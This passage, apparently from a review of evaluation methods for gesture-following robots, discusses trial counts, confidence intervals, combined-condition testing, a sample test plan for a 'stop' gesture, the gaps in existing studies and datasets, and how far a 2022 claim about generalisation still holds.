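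Accuracy in the worst condition can reveal a weakness that the average hides. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated robot arms while changing one of seven conditions at a time. The model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of the original tasks and in an average of 72.9% under the seven changes. Its lowest success rate was 37.2%, when the arm started from a different position.

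With few trials per condition, the lowest score is partly due to bad luck. If a robot's true success rate is 90% in each of 81 conditions, and each is tested 20 times, there is about a 60% chance that at least one condition will score 70% or less. A team should therefore repeat the worst condition with new trials before drawing conclusions from it.

### How many trials are enough

Success rates from small tests are very uncertain. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with the result. For an observed rate p in n trials, its ends are

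[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 13 successes in 20 trials, the size of each HABIT test, p is 0.65 and the formula gives

(0.746 ± 0.230) / 1.192

or about 43% to 82%. With only ten trials, the interval for eight successes runs from 49% to 94%, according to a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026).

Comparing two robots takes more trials than most teams run. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% success rate and a 70% one requires about 356 trials per robot. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials for a claim about a single task.

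Rare, dangerous errors need a different calculation. If the true rate of wrong approaches is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at one-sided 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 15, this gives the 18% mentioned earlier for the greeter robot's "stop" trials. To show that the rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 trials with no wrong approaches. If one occurs, the team needs 473 trials in total.

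Teams can save trials when they only want to know which of two versions is better. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose a method that updates a running score after each pair of trials and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The score X starts at 1, and each pair changes it to

X × [1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)]

where r_new and r_old are the two results, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a win for the new version multiplies X by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The team declares the new version better if X reaches 20, which eight wins in a row would achieve. If the new version is no better, X has at most a 5% chance of ever getting there.

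Partial credit makes Snyder and colleagues' method faster. For example, a robot that slows down without halting could score 0.5. They report that the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials. It would be suitable for choosing between two classifiers, but it can't show that wrong approaches happen less than 1% of the time.

### Why five people can't replace three hundred

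All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but repeated trials by the same person are not. Suppose one person in ten raises a hand in a way the robot always misclassifies as "come". A group of five has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including no such person, and the robot could then pass thousands of trials with that group. A group of 29 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

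The greeter robot's 15 trials came from five people. If the result of a trial depended entirely on the person, the 15 trials would count as five, and the highest rate of wrong approaches compatible with the data would be 45% instead of 18%. The correct upper limit is probably between those two figures.

Robotics researchers have the same problem with objects and sites. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, explains that a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects are tested, however often the robot handles each one. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, recommends treating a whole run as one unit when earlier jobs affect later ones. It also warns that statistical corrections for such groups can be unreliable when there are few groups. For gestures, the simplest solution is to recruit more people and ask each person to do less.

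### Changing several things at once

A robot might recognise a gloved hand in bright light and a bare hand in dim light, yet miss a gloved hand in dim light. When only one condition changes, the classifier can still use the remaining cues.

Fei and colleagues tested for such effects by changing two conditions at a time. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.8% of tasks with new lighting and 59.7% with a new camera view. If the two changes caused failures independently, its success rate with both would be

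97.1% × (85.8 / 97.1) × (59.7 / 97.1) ≈ 53%

When two changes were tested together, the model consistently succeeded less often than it would have if their effects were independent. Testing only one change at a time would therefore have overstated how well the model works at ordinary sites, where several things differ at once.

Testing every combination of conditions takes many trials. Four factors with three levels each, such as three distances and three kinds of light, give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. At 20 trials each, that is 1,620 trials, or 81 hours at three minutes per trial. Changing one factor at a time takes nine conditions and 180 trials. Gao and colleagues changed one factor at a time and still ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots, with five trials per condition in their main benchmark.

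Several recent benchmarks limit the amount of testing by selecting which combinations of changes to test. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) first varies each factor alone on a small set of simulated tasks to find levels of change that make a task harder but still possible. It then keeps a few representative combinations. Across 12 models, the average robustness score fell from 16.5 to 2.9 as the number of categories of change combined rose from one to three (what the robot sees, where things are, and how its arm moves). The combinations also differed in other ways, so the number of categories may not explain the whole fall.

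*Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) includes a condition that applies all its changes together. This is a low-effort way to stress-test a gesture-following robot. Success would be reassuring, but a failure wouldn't show what caused it.

Another compromise is a classical statistical design that tests every pair of levels from different factors. For four factors with three levels each, nine carefully chosen conditions are enough, which is no more than changing one factor at a time requires. This design can miss problems that occur only when three particular changes are made at once, and if the robot fails in one condition, finding the cause takes follow-up trials.

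### What robot benchmarks would add

The simulated benchmarks above give robots written instructions, so they can't measure how well a robot follows gestures, but some of their methods would transfer. Fei and colleagues tested whether models used the instruction at all. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as with the original one on one set of tasks. When the instruction named a different object, models often carried on with the original task, and success fell almost to zero. A gesture test could repeat each trial with no gesture and with a different one. If the robot behaves the same way each time, it isn't following the gesture.

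*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) starts by defining the range of environments over which a robot's average performance matters. For a greeter robot, this would mean listing the kinds of lobby it will work in and choosing test sites from that list, rather than testing in the most convenient place.

Simulation can also supply many more trials than real robots can. *RoboDojo* (2026) combines 42 simulated tasks, for quick feedback during development, with 18 real-world tasks that follow standard procedures. *X2Real* (2026) notes that the number of available robots and test environments limits real-world evaluation. For gestures, a simulator would also need realistic people who hesitate, repeat themselves and react to mistakes.

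*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three service robots, first in the laboratory or a closed-off area and then in public places. A panel of specialists agreed on the measures in advance, and safety experts set a pass or fail criterion for each safety test. A sweeping robot removed all ten coffee spills in a closed-off part of a station underpass, but spread the coffee around in the later public test.

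The park-cleaning robot shows why an independent count matters. Its log listed 219 pieces of litter from one run, while the panel counted 23, all of them pieces the panel had put down. Most of the difference was litter already in the park, but the log also recorded rotten leaves as cigarette butts. A gesture-following robot's log would have a similar weakness, because it can't include commands the robot failed to detect.

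The study also shows how limited field evidence can be. A library robot scored 35.7% for recommending books in the laboratory and 43.2% in a public library, but each figure comes from a single conversation. The team didn't keep systematic records of the software versions, so nobody can test exactly the same robots again.

### A test plan for one "stop" gesture

Suppose a company wants to claim that its robot almost never approaches a visitor who raises a hand to stop it. It should first write down what counts as success, for example halting within half a metre, and then freeze the software and the threshold. Tests on recordings of people or places left out of the training data can rule out weak classifiers before anyone stands in front of the robot.

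The live trial could use these nine conditions, which cover every pair of levels.

| Condition | Distance | Light | Hand | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m | Bright | Bare | None |
| 2 | 2 m | Dim | Gloved | One walks past |
| 3 | 2 m | From behind the person | Partly hidden | One waves to a friend |
| 4 | 4 m | Bright | Gloved | One waves to a friend |
| 5 | 4 m | Dim | Partly hidden | None |
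| 6 | 4 m | From behind the person | Bare | One walks past |
| 7 | 6 m | Bright | Partly hidden | One walks past |
| 8 | 6 m | Dim | Bare | One waves to a friend |
| 9 | 6 m | From behind the person | Gloved | None |

At each of six new sites, 54 new people take part, six in each condition. Each person makes the "stop" gesture once while the robot drives towards them. That gives 324 trials, enough to show that the rate of wrong approaches is below 1% if the robot makes none. At five minutes per person, the testing takes 27 hours. The company must decide in advance whether it will add people after a failure, because continuing until the result looks good would make the robot seem safer than it is.

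Each person also beckons the robot once and walks past it once without gesturing, in random order, because otherwise a robot that halts for everybody would pass. A supervisor holds an emergency stop button, and every use of it during a "stop" trial counts as a failure.

Someone who didn't build the robot watches a video of each "stop" trial and scores it as a timely halt, a late halt, no response or an approach. The report gives counts for every condition as well as the total. If the robot makes no wrong approaches in the 36 trials of one condition, that only shows that the rate of wrong approaches in that condition is below about 8%, so the 1% claim applies to all nine conditions combined. Six sites is also a small sample. If one building in ten had a feature that confused the robot, there would be a 53% chance that none of the six had it.

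The robot also needs to be tested among people who aren't giving it commands. If it makes no false activations in 24 hours, the company can claim with the same 95% confidence that it averages fewer than one per eight-hour shift. This assumes that false activations occur independently and that the 24 hours include busy periods.

If the company changes the threshold or retrains the classifier because of these results, the 324 people become part of the development data, and the next test needs new people.

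## What current studies have and have not tested

Eight of the studies described so far report their tests in enough detail to compare. They cover cameras, radar, skeletons and learned policies, but they were hand-picked. In contrast, Jalayer and colleagues searched four academic databases systematically and found 498 documents, of which 129 remained after they removed duplicates and screened titles and abstracts, before a final round of closer reading. Picking papers with informative tests probably makes the field look more thorough than it is. The table therefore shows what some researchers have tried, but gives little indication of how common it is.

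"No" means the researchers describe no such test. "Not reported" means they ran a test but don't state whether it included the condition. Damaged input covers haze, blur, interference and missing joints.

| Study | New people | New place | Damaged input | Unknown gestures | Several people | Live robot | People in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADDY | Not reported | Yes | Yes | No | No | In a separate sea trial | Not reported |
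| Radar-controlled arm (Song and colleagues) | Not reported | Tried, not scored | Interference, also in training | No | Not reported | Yes | At most 5 |
| DiG-Net (Bamani Beeri and colleagues) | Not reported | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Not reported |
| NUGGET (Käs and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported | Not scored separately | No | Recorded, not tested | No | Not reported |
| FR-GESTURE (Foteinos and colleagues) | Yes | No | Not scored separately | No | No | No | 1 |
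| SocioGesture (Fu and colleagues) | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Learned later, rejection not scored | Timed, not scored | Yes | 20 |
| GIVE (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Object layout only | No | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| HABIT (two-armed robot) | Yes | Background only | No | No | Yes, without gestures | Yes | 3 |

SocioGesture tested 20 people in three separate groups: ten in turn on recordings, five in the recorded test of the larger vocabulary, and five in the live trial. The figures for GIVE and HABIT come from their tests on new people, but each includes one person who was also in the training data.

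### New people or new places, but not both

Four of the eight teams clearly tested people who were new to the system. Fewer teams tested any other kind of novelty, except damaged input. The four studies included only 25 new people in total, 20 of them in SocioGesture.

Of the teams in the table, only CADDY and DiG-Net clearly scored recognition in new places, and neither reports whether the people there were also new. The difficulty of moving a robot may explain part of this pattern. A team with a working robot can invite a stranger into the laboratory more easily than it can move the robot to another building, while a team that only needs recordings has only a camera to move.

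A study outside the table shows that a recogniser can be tested on new people and new environments at once. Bamani and colleagues did this with their 2023 long-range recogniser, the forerunner of DiG-Net, though it had to distinguish only five commands from each other and from whatever else people were doing.

### The emptier columns

Three teams artificially degraded the input, using recordings. Fu and colleagues then tested a live robot, but they describe no live trials in which something hid the person's hands.

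No study in the table measured how often a system acts on a gesture it was never taught. DiG-Net and NUGGET include a class for other movements, but their classifiers were trained on examples of that class, so it doesn't fill this gap.

None of the teams tested what happens when a gesture's meaning changes, so the table has no column for it. In the radar study, however, drawing an "S" in the air tells the arm to put the object down during the pick-and-place task, while in another task it is the emergency stop. If an operator who had learned the "S" as an emergency stop used it during pick-and-place, the arm would put the object down instead of stopping. The arm also slows down when people come close, so its safety doesn't depend on the gesture alone.

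There are almost no tests with several people in view. Käs and colleagues have 2,260 training clips that show more than one person, but no such test clips. Fu and colleagues measured how long their greeter robot takes to process three people, but not how well it recognises them. The slower processing could itself cause errors. With three people in view, the robot handles 24 frames a second instead of 30, so its 16-frame window covers 0.67 seconds instead of 0.53, and the same gesture appears 25% faster in the classifier's input.

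The greeter robot also picks one person to interact with from everyone in view, then focuses on that person. Fu and colleagues don't explain what happens if somebody else raises a hand to stop the robot.

In all the live trials, people made gestures on request, mostly one at a time, which can hide problems with sequences. The greeter robot is set to wait at least five seconds between actions. If this applies to "stop" as well, a person who beckons the robot and then changes their mind could wait up to five seconds for it to halt. At half a metre per second, it would travel 2.5 metres in that time, unless it first came within one metre of the person, where it stops approaching. The robot may well exempt "stop", but a trial of separate gestures wouldn't show whether it does.

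### Claims that go further than the tests

Bamani Beeri and colleagues conclude that DiG-Net, a gesture-recognition network, significantly improves the quality of life and independence of people with mobility impairments. They recorded 16 people aged 25 to 44, all recruited in one region, and don't report that any participant had an impairment. They ran the network on the kind of small computer that robots carry, but report no trial in which a robot responded to anyone. The results support a claim about recognising gestures from far away, but testing the claim about independence would require disabled people to use a robot for daily tasks.

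The same team also tested how well people do at the task, which most of the others didn't. Ten volunteers watched clips on a monitor and identified 84% of moving gestures and 68% of static ones recorded at 25 to 30 metres. This baseline helps in judging a robot's misses, since people may not be able to make out the gesture either. The comparison with DiG-Net is less reliable, because the team reports 94.9% both as the network's accuracy on moving gestures at that range and as its mean average precision on the whole test set. One of the two labels may be wrong.

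Käs and colleagues call V-JEPA "robust", but as with the radar study, the evidence is thin, because the test may have contained no new people or settings. They have better evidence for calling their skeleton classifier robust, since on a separate dataset of traffic gestures it did well with new people and scored 95.1% from a new camera angle. Liu and colleagues claim that GIVE generalises to diverse participants, but their evidence comes from two new people with ten trials each.

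Reviews can repeat the highest reported accuracy without its test conditions. *Underwater Human-Robot and Human-Swarm Interaction* (Aldhaheri, Renda and De Masi, 2024) reports that deep networks such as SSD and Faster R-CNN have recognised divers' gestures with more than 90% accuracy, but gives no test conditions. On the CADDY dataset, Faster R-CNN exceeded 90% only in familiar places.

Foteinos and colleagues are the most careful of the group, since they list the reasons why their own dataset may not suit real rescues.

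### The datasets behind the field

Two of the papers include tables of earlier datasets, which give a wider view than eight studies can. Käs and colleagues list 17 datasets of whole-body and upper-body gestures, including their own. Foteinos and colleagues list eight for guiding mobile robots, five of them for drones. Three datasets appear in both tables. A selection from the two:

| Dataset | Purpose | People | Samples | Publicly available |
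|---|---|---|---|---|
| hiROS | General robot commands | 190 | About 7,500 | No |
| NATOPS | Aircraft handling signals | 20 | 9,600 | Yes |
| URGR | Ground robots, up to 25 m away | 16 | 347,483 | No |
| NUGGET | Warehouse robots | 13 | 11,569 | Yes |
| AUTH | Drones | 8 or 20 | 4,930 | No |
| UAV-Gesture | Drones | 8 | 119 or about 700 | On request, or no |
| FR-GESTURE | Rescue robots | 7 | 3,312 | Yes |
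| TCG | Traffic control | 5 | 250 | On request |

Of the 17 datasets that Käs and colleagues list, 15 have a stated number of participants, and the median is ten. The largest of these is hiROS, a non-public dataset that Tan and colleagues recorded for their study of freely chosen gestures. It has 190 participants, more than the other 14 combined (136).

A dataset can contain many images but few people. URGR, the dataset behind the 2023 long-range recogniser, has almost 22,000 images per person. Foteinos and colleagues first trained all four of their classifiers on HaGRID, a far larger general collection of hand images, but most of them still did much worse on a new person.

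For AUTH, the table by Käs and colleagues lists eight participants, while the one by Foteinos and colleagues lists 20, although both give the same number of samples. The 20 could be a mistake, since NATOPS, two rows further down in the same table, also has 20, but only the dataset's own documentation can confirm the correct figure. The difference is large enough to affect how a test on AUTH should be interpreted. If one person in ten makes a gesture in some unusual way, a group of eight has a 43% chance of including no such person, and a group of 20 has a 12% chance. The median of ten is the same with either figure.

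The two tables also give different sample counts for UAV-Gesture, 119 in one and about 700 in the other. One count may be of whole videos and the other of single repetitions of a gesture.

The places where datasets were recorded are harder to compare than the people in them. Käs and colleagues' comparison table has no column for place. Foteinos and colleagues record whether each dataset is from indoors or outdoors, and four of the eight they list include both, but "indoor" could mean one room or 20 buildings. The cameras also often differ from a robot's. For example, Käs and colleagues recorded NUGGET with five models of phone and a laptop.

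Only five of the 17 datasets were freely available when Käs and colleagues checked, and one of those five is computer-generated. Seven weren't available at all, three were available on request, and two had broken download links. Three of the eight datasets in the other table are public. This especially limits the held-out-dataset test, because teams need access to each other's recordings to run it.

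Underwater work has the same gaps. Aldhaheri and colleagues compare five kinds of underwater dataset by year, content and labelling, but not by number of divers. They count 9,239 stereo pairs of gesture images in CADDY, exactly half of the 18,478 images in the 2021 comparison, so that comparison used both images of every pair. Its whole random split is therefore at risk of leakage between paired images.

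### Evidence from robots in use

Field evidence would have to link the gesture a person made to how the robot classified it and what the robot then did. None of the eight studies provides this for a robot in routine use. The greeter robot's saved clips come closest, but the robot saves only clips that its classifier labeled with low confidence. The coffee robot in the university hallway took its orders on a touch screen.

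Driverless cars are an obvious case to study because police officers and road workers direct traffic by hand. When a car doesn't follow an officer's signal, it may have misread the gesture, failed to detect the officer, or classified the signal correctly and then followed a conflicting rule about lanes or traffic lights. Determining which happened requires the car's own logs.

The research datasets for recognizing traffic gestures are small. Besides TCG, one contains traffic-police gestures from eight people, and another has 3,354 samples, but Käs and colleagues could not say how many people took part. Their skeleton classifier's results on traffic gestures come from TCG, so they measure its performance on recordings, not in a car on the road.

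Simulation offers indirect evidence about how driving software handles realistic human movement. *HABIT: Human Action Benchmark for Interactive Traffic in CARLA* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025), which is unrelated to the robot dataset of the same name, adds 4,730 recorded human motions to a driving simulator. A driving system called InterFuser had no collisions on the simulator's standard test, where pedestrians follow simple scripts, but had 5.24 collisions per kilometre with the recorded motions.

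Two further tests help explain the failures. When all the pedestrians stayed where they were, some of them gesturing or looking around, 64% of the car's braking events were false alarms. In one example, the car stood still for 12 seconds in front of someone who did not intend to cross. When people crossed only from left to right, collisions rose to 8.35 per kilometre. The software kept predicting that they would move the other way, which the team attributes to unbalanced training data.

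These rates are probably too high for real streets. The simulated pedestrians steer around walls and parked cars but can walk into a moving car, whereas most real people would stop or jump back. The simulation shows that software can misjudge unscripted people, but it contains no traffic officers, so it does not test how well a car follows an officer's commands.

### Does the 2022 claim still hold?

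Wang and colleagues judged in 2022 that research on gesture-following robots had relied on settings the designers wanted rather than unfamiliar ones. The best evidence against making the same judgment today comes from tests of gesture recognition. Bamani and colleagues tested new people in new environments a year later, and Fu and colleagues' robot recognised nearly every gesture from people it had never seen. Several teams now publish results for haze, missing joints or new backgrounds, which were hard to find in 2022.

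Most tests of gesture-following robots stay close to the training set-up. They usually change one thing at a time, with a cooperative person who makes a known gesture on cue. When researchers moved further from the training set-up, such as by testing a new person in FR-GESTURE or a new location in CADDY, scores often fell sharply. Jalayer and colleagues found that systems generalise poorly between datasets, that too few datasets are made for human-robot interaction, and that studies test real-time performance inconsistently.

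The original claim by Wang and colleagues concerned reactions that robots had learned, while the strongest recent evidence concerns recognition. The greeter robot recognises gestures with a trained network but reacts by fixed rules. Among the systems with learned reactions, GIVE and HABIT were tested with new people but in only partly changed surroundings, and Cuan and colleagues tested their wheeled robot only in the atrium where it was trained. None of the three teams describes a trial at a new site.

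The claim is therefore out of date for gesture recognition. It still holds for learned reactions in these studies, although a hand-picked set can't rule out a counterexample elsewhere. It would be overturned by one good trial in which a robot with a learned policy responds to strangers' unscripted gestures at a site absent from its demonstrations.
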